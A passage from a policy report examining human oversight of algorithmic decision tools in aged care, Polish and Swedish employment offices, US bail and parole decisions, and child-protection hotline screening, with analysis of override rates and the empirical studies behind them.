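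MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing the problem, acting and learning from the result. Its main example, the telecommunications company One New Zealand, gives every AI agent a named business owner accountable for its results and releases agents to small groups of customers first. Aged care would have benefited from both practices.

However, the briefing defines high risk as significant financial, operational or reputational impact, which suits a company but is a poor measure for a public body. If the algorithm underfunds an older person who never complains, the department saves money and its reputation is unharmed. A public agency has to measure severity by what happens to the person. The interviews describe how companies allocate decisions, but do not test whether the scheme leads to better decisions.

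Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), written for private organisations, uses a grid of the severity and probability of harm. The organisation then chooses whether a person makes the decision, supervises and can intervene, or is not involved. It may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is practical. The grid also requires an estimate of probability, which nobody knows for the aged-care tool. The review figures are compatible with error rates from 0.5% to just over 20%, or from 1,000 to more than 40,000 wrong results in 200,000 assessments. An agency that guessed the lower figure could conclude that human review was unnecessary.

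Singapore's newer framework, published in January 2026, covers AI agents, which are software that can plan and carry out several steps by itself. It recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can use, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The aged-care algorithm only applies formulas, but an agent that could also cancel requests or book services would need a column in the matrix for what it may do without human approval.

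In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a finer engineering scale with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. The paper applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Rating each stage separately suits aged care, where a person gathers most of the information and an algorithm does nearly all the analysis.

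The scale is less helpful for the funding decision. Nominally, the decision is at level 5 because a delegate approves each result. But a delegate who disagrees can only send the answers back, and if they are correct, the result will be the same funding level. The scale describes how work is divided between a person and a machine, but does not cover whether the person may lawfully refuse the result.

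Public law requires an agency to identify who holds the power under the statute and whether they may delegate it. The agency generally also has to consider what the law makes relevant, give the affected person a fair hearing, and be able to defend the result on review. A company can assign a decision to any competent employee, but the department cannot give assessors the final say over funding by naming them in a table, because section 78 and the Rules would still apply.

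## Employment offices in Poland and Sweden: what an override rate does and does not show

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change the algorithm's funding level. Counsellors in Polish employment offices could change their software's result, but in the scheme's first months they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Swedish caseworkers doing similar work overrode their software in 13.5% of cases. A study of the Swedish jobseekers' outcomes found that those overrides probably did slightly more harm than good, at least in the short run, so a higher override rate is not necessarily a sign of better oversight.

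### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices had to sort every unemployed person into one of three "profiles", which determined the help that person could get. Software assigned the profile based on the answers to 24 questions. Eight of the answers, such as age and time out of work, came from the office's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview.

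Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, analysed the scoring after a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to it in court. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant that the state considered the person less employable. Some examples:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Education no higher than lower secondary | 8 |
| Cannot say when they could start work | 8 |
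| Thinks the employment office should find them work | 7 |
| Out of work for two years or more | 6 |
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Female | 1 |

A total of 22 or less put someone in profile I, 23 to 59 in profile II, and 60 or more in profile III. People in profile II could get the most help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in profile I could mostly use only job placement, because they were expected to find work anyway. People in profile III could not use any of the regular programmes, and offices rarely ran the special ones meant for them. They did not have to look for work to keep their free health insurance. About 30% of unemployed people were in this group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

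*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to office directors for the exact override rate. Counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, or about 1 in 170. AlgorithmWatch's figure of just under 1 in 100 appears to come from the same early statistics. Later research put the share below 4%, so 0.58% may not hold for the whole five years.

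Nearly half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. But each change required a written justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor that year. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's tendency to over-rely on machines and neglected working conditions like these.

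Counsellors could also influence the profile before the software calculated it, and the override rate does not include this. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, for example, so some counsellors ticked the nearest one, such as "too much competition". Suppose a client has 56 points from the other questions and is registering both for help with finding a job and for health insurance, but the form accepts only one main reason. If the counsellor ticks job help, the total stays at 56 and the client is in profile II, but if the counsellor ticks health insurance, the total rises to 60 and the client loses access to nearly every programme.

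An override did not necessarily help the jobseeker either. The ministry's manual told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match their answers. This rule was meant to catch people trying to outsmart the system.

In a government evaluation, 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low override rate did not mean that staff trusted the results.

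The scheme ended because of its legal basis and its unfairness, not because counsellors rarely intervened. The Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to define the personal data the tool used. The government then legislated to abolish profiling by December 2019.

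### Two offices with the same override rate

Nobody can calculate the counsellors' catch rate without knowing how many Polish profiles were wrong. In an invented example, two offices each handle 10,000 yes-or-no cases. In each office, the software is wrong in 500 cases and reviewers override 200.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 180 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 | 190 |
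| Wrong outputs missed | 320 | 490 |
| Errors after review | 340 | 680 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 36% | 2% |
| False override rate | 0.2% | 2% |

Without review, each office would make 500 errors. Reviewers in Office A cut that number by 160, while reviewers in Office B add 180. Office B's reviewers are no more likely to override a wrong output than a correct one, so they would do just as well by choosing 200 files at random.

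An override rate does set some limits, provided the office has an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they override, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong

In both offices, reviewers can correct at most 40% of wrong outputs (2% ÷ 5%), and Office A nearly reaches that limit. If 5% of Polish profiles were wrong, an override rate of 0.58% means that counsellors corrected at most 12% of them. If reviewers override 13.5% of outputs and only 5% of all outputs are wrong, they must be overriding correct outputs in at least 8.5% of all cases.

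### How Swedish caseworkers could depart from the algorithm

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a draft paper, measures how overrides affected jobseekers at Sweden's Public Employment Service. It covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022.

The service's algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months without help. It uses 26 inputs, including age, education, country of birth and previous periods of unemployment. The service had little data on individuals and could not verify what they reported about themselves, so the algorithm relied heavily on averages for each person's postcode. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

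The algorithm produces a score, and a cut-off turns the score into one of three recommendations: searching for work independently, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as vocational training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score. They then met the jobseeker remotely and made the decision, under these rules:

- Moving someone into job search assistance against the recommendation required a committee's approval.
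- Moving someone out of job search assistance required a recorded reason, and the service strongly advised against it.
- Caseworkers could otherwise decide freely, for example by giving intensive support to someone whom the algorithm expected to manage alone.

A wrong output is harder to define here than in the two-office example. The service aims to help people at high risk of long-term unemployment, but also to get as many people as possible into work. Suppose a programme would raise one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 20% to 22% and another's from 50% to 65%. The second person would gain more from the programme, although the first needs help more. An algorithm that ranks people only by risk would put the first person ahead, even if its predictions were perfect, but a caseworker might reasonably choose the second. Rambjer therefore tests the overrides against each aim instead of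 calculating a catch rate.

### How the study isolates the effect of overrides

Caseworkers choose which recommendations to override, so comparing the jobseekers affected with everyone else would be misleading. Rambjer avoids this problem by using the booking system. Jobseekers pick a time slot online without knowing whom they will meet, and the service spreads the slots among caseworkers in no particular pattern, so each caseworker should see a similar mix of people. Consistent with this, jobseekers' characteristics did not predict whether they met a caseworker who overrode often.

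The first test is about need. If the service is good at identifying who can manage alone, many of the people it leaves to search independently should find jobs. The difficulty is that nobody can observe how people sent to a programme would have done without it. (Studies of judges' bail decisions, covered later in this report, have a similar problem.)

Rambjer takes everyone whose score is above a given cut-off and compares caseworkers who left different shares of this group to search alone. Extending a line through these caseworkers' results to a share of 100% gives an estimate of how many in the group would have found work if the service had left them all to search alone, as the algorithm recommended. Rambjer then compares this estimate with the results of caseworkers who left the same overall share of jobseekers to search alone.

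In the second test, which covers total employment, Rambjer examines whether jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with a high override rate were more or less likely to be in full-time work later. To avoid circularity, Rambjer calculates the caseworker's rate for each jobseeker from that caseworker's other cases.

### What the overrides did to jobseekers

On the first test, the employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than if caseworkers had followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random selection. The service's own decision to make the cut-off depend on how long a person had been unemployed did almost as much harm, reducing the algorithm's advantage over random selection from 2.8 points to 1.8.

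Compared with no overrides, the average override rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points, or 14 people in every 1,000. Given the study's margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 25. Cumulative earnings were around 3% lower. If caseworkers had accepted a worse result on need to help people who would gain more from a programme, total employment should have risen.

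At 12 months the estimated effect on employment was about half as large, plausibly anywhere from 21 fewer people in work per 1,000 to 7 more. Only about half the cases had tax records going that far. The longer follow-up matters because people on a programme have less time to look for work, so a useful programme can lower employment at first. Rambjer found a slightly smaller effect after excluding people who were still on a programme, which suggests that lost search time does not fully explain it. But training may take more than a year to raise employment.

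The study also leaves out people under 25 and anyone who registered at a local office, often because they needed a translator or had no electronic ID. Those who registered at a local office generally had worse prospects, and a caseworker's judgement might be more useful for them. In April 2023 the service replaced the algorithm with a more accurate one that also lists the most important factors behind each prediction. The service's caseworkers can now override in any direction without approval. The results give good reason not to assume that the 2022 overrides helped people find work quickly, but they do not settle whether the overrides helped in the long run or how well the present system works.

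### Breaking the rate down

The most useful breakdown is by direction. Rambjer gives these counts for a slightly larger version of the sample:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search independently | 118,818 | 10,953 | 9% |
| Join a programme | 12,545 | 6,832 | 54% |
| All | 131,363 | 17,785 | 13.5% |

Caseworkers rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to join a programme, which the overall override rate doesn't show. But most overrides moved people from independent search into a programme, because the algorithm recommended independent search much more often. Rambjer's estimates suggest that moving people into programmes reduced employment at six months and moving people out increased it, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect.

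The override rate also depends on what counts as an override. The table excludes 2,008 people whom caseworkers moved from job search assistance to intensive support, and including them would raise the overall rate to 15%. The service had no single record of each decision, so the study usually counts someone as searching independently if they started no programme within three months. Some apparent overrides of intensive support may therefore be cases where the person found a job first or was still waiting for a place.

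Override rates for individual caseworkers can show who departs from the software unusually often, but they are a poor guide to who overrides it well. Caseworkers who beat the algorithm on the first test had an average override rate of 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for the rest, and the two groups had similar experience. An office should compare only caseworkers who handle similar cases, and should look at their results as well as their override rates.

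Comparing override rates between groups of jobseekers can be just as misleading, because similar rates can have unequal effects. Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations for men and 13.4% for women, but the overrides raised the share of men in programmes from 8.4% to 14.3%, and the share of women only from 9.7% to 12.3%.

The override rate was 18% for immigrants and 12% for natives. The share of immigrants in programmes barely changed, from 16.1% to 15.3%, because overrides into and out of programmes nearly cancelled out. The share of natives almost doubled, from 6.6% to 12.7%. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers corrected a bias in favour of immigrants but lowered employment among natives, while immigrants' employment was unaffected. That last finding is uncertain, because the estimate for immigrants is also negative and too imprecise to show that they were affected differently from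 natives. The claim of bias also depends on whether the programmes help, because extra places would not otherwise favour immigrants.

Reasons for overrides are most useful when an office can match them to outcomes. The next table covers people whom caseworkers moved from job search assistance to independent search. The benchmark is Rambjer's estimate that 55.6% of all jobseekers would find full-time work within six months if they searched alone.

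| Recorded reason | People | Employment compared with benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or starts a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Sits on a company's board, so is ineligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

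Only the second reason is a disagreement with the algorithm's prediction, and on average caseworkers seem to have been right, although the benchmark is not an exact match for this group. The first reason is a fact the service could collect at registration, so that caseworkers would not have to correct it later. The last deserves a closer look, because few of these people found work quickly and the caseworker could have insisted on the programme. Recording all five reasons as "caseworker disagreed" would hide these differences.

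### When a rate is very low or very high

An office with a very low override rate should check whether overriding is harder than accepting, as it was in Poland. It should time both actions, ask staff what happens to people who override often, and confirm that the override function works. It should also look for an unusual number of totals just above or below a cut-off, which may mean reviewers are changing the answers instead of the result. If none of these checks explains the low rate, the software may be good.

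If the override rate is very high, the office should first check whether the overrides are concentrated in one type of recommendation, as in Sweden. The software may not account for a common circumstance, such as a job that starts next month, or the cut-off may be in the wrong place. Reviewers may have a different aim from the one the software was built for, in which case managers need to resolve the difference with them. Or reviewers may be ignoring the software altogether. Swedish caseworkers treated people just above and just below the cut-off almost identically, so the recommendation had no visible effect on their decisions in those cases.

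The office has to check a sample of accepted cases as well as overridden ones, whether the override rate is low or high, because every error reviewers missed is among the cases they accepted (see the section on US food assistance).

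## Bail decisions in the United States: did judges' overrides improve results?

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may override. Overrides are harder to evaluate here than in Sweden's employment offices, where it was later known whether each jobseeker had a job. Nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court and avoided another arrest if released.

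### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge's decisions determine which cases have an outcome on record. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) call this the selective labels problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Cases without a recorded outcome differ from the rest, so leaving them out can reverse the result.

In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, the judge releases 800. The algorithm would also have released 800, but its choices differ from the judge's for 200 people. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

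| Group | People | Would commit misconduct if released | On record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 700 | 70 | Yes |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 100 | 50 | No |
| Judge and algorithm both detain | 100 | 60 | No |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 100 committed misconduct, a rate of 12.5%. The algorithm would also have released 800 people, of whom 120 would have committed misconduct, a rate of 15%, so the judge's overrides helped. A researcher who scored the algorithm only on people with recorded outcomes would wrongly conclude that it did better than the judge, because 70 of those 700 people committed misconduct, a rate of 10%. That score omits the 100 people the judge detained against the algorithm's recommendation, half of whom would have committed misconduct.

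A real court would not know the 50 in the third row. If that number were below 30, the overrides would have done harm, but the court's records would be the same.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) estimated the missing outcomes in a large mid-Atlantic city. They concluded that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. The figures below come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same main results.

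The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

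A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one, because fewer people are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they move the algorithm's cut-off until it would release 85% too. The measure is:

effect of a judge's overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

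Both rates count only released defendants. A positive result means the overrides made decisions less accurate. The result is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more or fewer of them.

The algorithm's rate depends on the missing outcomes, so the researchers estimate it much as Rambjer did with Swedish caseworkers. Defendants go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges on similar shifts should see similar people. The researchers take the defendants below a given risk score, fit a line through the judges' results for that group, and extend it to a release rate of 100%, which some judges nearly reach. They repeat this for a range of cut-off scores.

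By this method, 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the city had released everyone. Among those the algorithm recommended releasing, the figure was 13.8%.

At the judges' actual release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen people to release at random. This estimate is much less certain than the estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm. Given the margins of error, the share who did worse than chance could be from about 41% to 97%, and the share who did worse than the algorithm from about 78% to 100%.

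The estimates imply, oddly, that judges on average detained safer people than they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those people committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, then only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. The margin of error on that 9% runs from zero to about 20%, because the estimate depends heavily on where the extended line ends up.

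If judges released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall, but the number of people committing misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because 17 more of them would be free.

The main result holds up better than this might suggest. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and assumed the best and then the worst about only the few defendants beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Making those assumptions about every detained defendant gives a range of 0% to 98%, which is too wide to tell us much.

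### What set the better judges apart

The better judges followed the algorithm no more often than the others, and the two groups had similar experience, politics and legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the only background difference that stood out.

The better judges and the others weighed the algorithm's inputs, such as age and previous convictions, in nearly the same way. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges did better than their model, and the others did worse than theirs. Whatever else the judges considered therefore improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

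Some of those additions appear in the reports that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is very informative about risk. They also gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, for example that a defendant might threaten a witness, even though these warnings help predict misconduct.

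The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. The better judges' release rate barely changed. Misconduct did not fall noticeably after these events, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

The groups also set different release conditions. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money, without being told what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release.

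To assess fairness, the study compares how often judges release white and non-white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have a smaller racial gap, though a gap remained. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the less accurate ones reported putting more weight on race, and the more accurate ones reported putting more on mental health, addiction and money. The sample is small, and judges may not report such things candidly.

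Limiting overrides to the better judges would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Differences between judges do seem to last. A judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the individual estimates were generally too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably. Few agencies will have that many comparable cases for each reviewer. It would be easier to teach everyone to ignore a missing telephone number, or to add the useful facts to the algorithm.

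### The Dane County trial

The city study has no cases in which judges worked without the algorithm, so it cannot show whether the recommendations helped them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county showed judges the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment, at a random half of first court hearings. The assessment uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risks of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go home without paying.

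An October 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper reports on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. The 2025 journal version also uses interim data and reaches the same conclusions.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
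| Cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Judges who saw the recommendation overrode it in 24% of cases, and judges who had not seen it disagreed with it in 30%. Most of the overrides were probably disagreements that would have existed anyway, rather than the result of judges weighing the recommendation and rejecting it. Reviewers cannot distinguish the two from an ordinary override log.

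The trial can measure whether the advice reduced errors even though some outcomes are missing. Because the county chose the hearings at random, both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or unnecessary cash bail. Therefore:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

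The court's records show the correct signature bonds. If the advice raised them by two per 100 cases, it must have cut unnecessary cash bail by two per 100. This inference holds as long as the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It could fail if judges told defendants their scores, because that might directly change how defendants behave.

The trial compares three arrangements.

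- **Judge with advice against judge alone.** The advice made no statistically significant difference to the error rate, whichever of the three risks the researchers used to define an error. Nor did judges who saw the advice become clearly better at overriding it correctly.
- **Algorithm alone against judge alone.** The algorithm would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail. No hearing left the decision to the algorithm, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its results, but even the favourable end of that range was worse than the judges on this measure.
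- **Algorithm alone against judge with advice.** The pattern was much the same.

How strongly the results favour judges depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour judges over the algorithm only when one unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent arrests, the threshold is 0.35. No weighting between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the algorithm. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it would also have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges. That result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

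*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found that showing judges the assessment moved their decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the assessment and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of all defendants whose judges received assessments were arrested again before trial, compared with 27% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

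The report offers two likely explanations. First, the assessment did not sort people well, since defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail seems to have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they received. If so, even perfect overrides could have changed the outcome for only about one defendant in 20.

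In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the assessment at all eligible hearings from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The city's algorithm beat most judges, but Dane County's algorithm alone did worse than judges. The main reason is probably that the two studies treat release rates differently. The city study adjusts the algorithm to be exactly as lenient as each judge, whereas the Dane County trial uses the algorithm's recommendations as they stand. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. An algorithm that recommends cash bail so much more often will almost inevitably recommend it unnecessarily more often. With a higher cut-off for recommending cash bail,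 it might have come closer to the judges' results.

The tools also differed. The city built its algorithm from local cases and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model did. Dane County adopted an assessment developed elsewhere, which was a weak predictor there.

The judges' decisions were also slightly different. The city study sorts defendants by whether they were released or stayed in jail. In Dane County, defendants given cash bail could pay and go home, so the trial evaluates the type of bail rather than detention itself.

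The findings are therefore compatible. An algorithm can rank defendants better than most judges and still make recommendations that are too harsh to follow in every case. Good advice also won't help judges who reject it in the wrong cases. An agency therefore needs to test the cut-off separately from the score, because either can be wrong when the other is sound.

The wording of a recommendation can also matter, apart from the information in the score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge who follows the algorithm's advice to release someone could point to that advice if the release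 goes badly.

Elections appear to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Reviewers under public scrutiny may therefore override less often only because overriding has become riskier for them.

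### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole avoids part of the missing-outcome problem because everyone on parole is already out of prison, but researchers still don't know how each person would have done under a different level of supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people in Georgia whose risk scores were close to a cut-off between levels. Officers followed the algorithm for 6,157 of them, chose stricter supervision for 1,254 and chose lighter supervision for 941. The draft concludes that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that the lighter ones had no significant effect.

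This would be encouraging, but the design is too doubtful to rely on. The conclusion requires that people were assigned to officers at random. The paper says that it introduced random assignment, yet it uses administrative records of people released between 2013 and 2015 and says that officers' caseloads are often not random. People who received stricter supervision also had fewer previous felony and drug arrests than those for whom officers followed the algorithm. That difference could explain why 55% of the first group were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of the second.

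Even with random assignment, the result would not show that officers chose well. Stricter supervision might reduce arrests for anyone near the cut-off, in which case officers could have achieved the same result by choosing among them at random. To test officers' judgement, a study would have to compare the people they chose with similar people chosen at random for the same supervision.

### When a lawful override counts as an error

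Both bail studies define a good decision by what the defendant does before trial. But bail law has other aims, so a judge may override for a proper legal reason and still appear in the data to have made a mistake.

The objection is weaker in the mid-Atlantic city than it would be in most places. By law, judges there may consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on the risk of misconduct. A judge who releases someone because they would lose their job if detained is acting outside the law. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every subgroup by race, age, education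 and seriousness of the charge. These checks make it unlikely that different priorities explain the whole result, although they would not reveal a judge who pursues some other aim in cases that look the same in the records.

Dane County is a clearer example of the problem. At the time of the randomized trial, Wisconsin's bail statute, reprinted in the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, allowed judges to set cash bail only in the amount needed to make sure the defendant came to court. Judges could impose other conditions to protect the public, such as an order to stay away from somebody, but they couldn't demand money for that purpose. Suppose a defendant has a high risk of a new arrest but has never missed a hearing. The judge overrides a recommendation of cash bail, as the law requires, and police later arrest the defendant for theft. When the researchers use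 new arrests to define errors, they count this lawful decision as an error.

The trial's results for missed court dates therefore best match what cash bail was legally for. They agree with the other results: the advice did not significantly improve judges' decisions, and the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. However, judges were clearly better than the algorithm overall only if imposing unnecessary bail was a worse mistake than failing to impose it when it was needed. Bail law arguably supports that view, since people awaiting trial are legally innocent.

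Both outcomes are also imperfect measures of what matters under the law. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may be arrested for things that go unnoticed elsewhere. The trial also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed misconduct on a signature bond, even if that person would have done the same on cash bail. If about 95% of defendants behave the same way under either condition, many of these "correct" decisions cost the defendant money without preventing misconduct.

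An agency that wants to score its reviewers' overrides should first list every aim the law allows for that decision and have reviewers record which one they were pursuing. It can then use later outcomes to assess overrides that rested on a prediction, and ask a second official to read the others. Outcomes alone will not be enough where the law gives a decision many aims. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues make this point about sentencing, in which judges may weigh several purposes and the algorithm usually predicts only some of them.

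## Child-protection hotlines: a software fault and a field experiment

When someone calls a child-protection hotline in the United States, officials have to decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. Investigations are intrusive and can end with a child in foster care, but closing the wrong case can leave a child in danger.

Two American counties provide unusually direct evidence on how officials use risk scores in this decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault displayed wrong scores for about two and a half years, so researchers could check whether staff followed them. In a Colorado county, researchers gave staff a similar score for randomly chosen families and used hospital records to see what happened to the children.

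### How a call becomes an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of physical, sexual or other abuse. For other concerns, such as neglect or parents' drug use, staff may investigate or close the report. These discretionary reports make up about 82% of the total, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

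The hotline worker, called a screener, listens to the caller, looks up the family in the county's databases and enters the details. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, then produces a score from 1 to 20 based on records such as earlier child-welfare reports and contact with the courts. The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years. If there are several children, the screener sees the highest score.

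In the tool's early years, a removal-risk score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could approve closing the case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a newer version of this rule. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software sets the decision to "investigate". If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it sets the decision to "close". Supervisors may override either default and regularly do. In these cases screeners see only a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

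### What screeners did with the wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's data. Some returned zero when the true number was higher, so the tool might score a family with three earlier reports as if it had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied decisions up to December 2017. They reran the model on corrected data to find the score each screener should have seen, and compared it with the score shown on the screen. Most of the paired scores were equal or close. Some differences had causes other than the fault, such as the county later identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser. After removing cases in which staff had no choice, they had 11,802 reports.

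When the software displayed a mandatory flag, staff investigated 66% of cases. When it displayed the flag by mistake, they investigated 57%. If the flag is the system output, then:

- the catch rate was 100% − 57% = 43%
- the false override rate was below 34%, because staff must have investigated more than 66% of correctly flagged cases for the overall figure to be 66%.

Staff were therefore at least 9 percentage points more likely to override a wrong flag than a correct one, even though any override needed a supervisor's approval. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families.

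Some of those investigations may still have been justified. Most scoring errors were small, so many of these families probably belonged just below the cut-off, and the call itself may have given good reason for a visit. A score is "wrong" in this study if it differs from the model's correct calculation, which can itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

Screeners handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, screeners mostly behaved as if it were correct, except in the highest band. They may find it easier to notice a history that the score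 missed than to recognise an exaggerated score, or they may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

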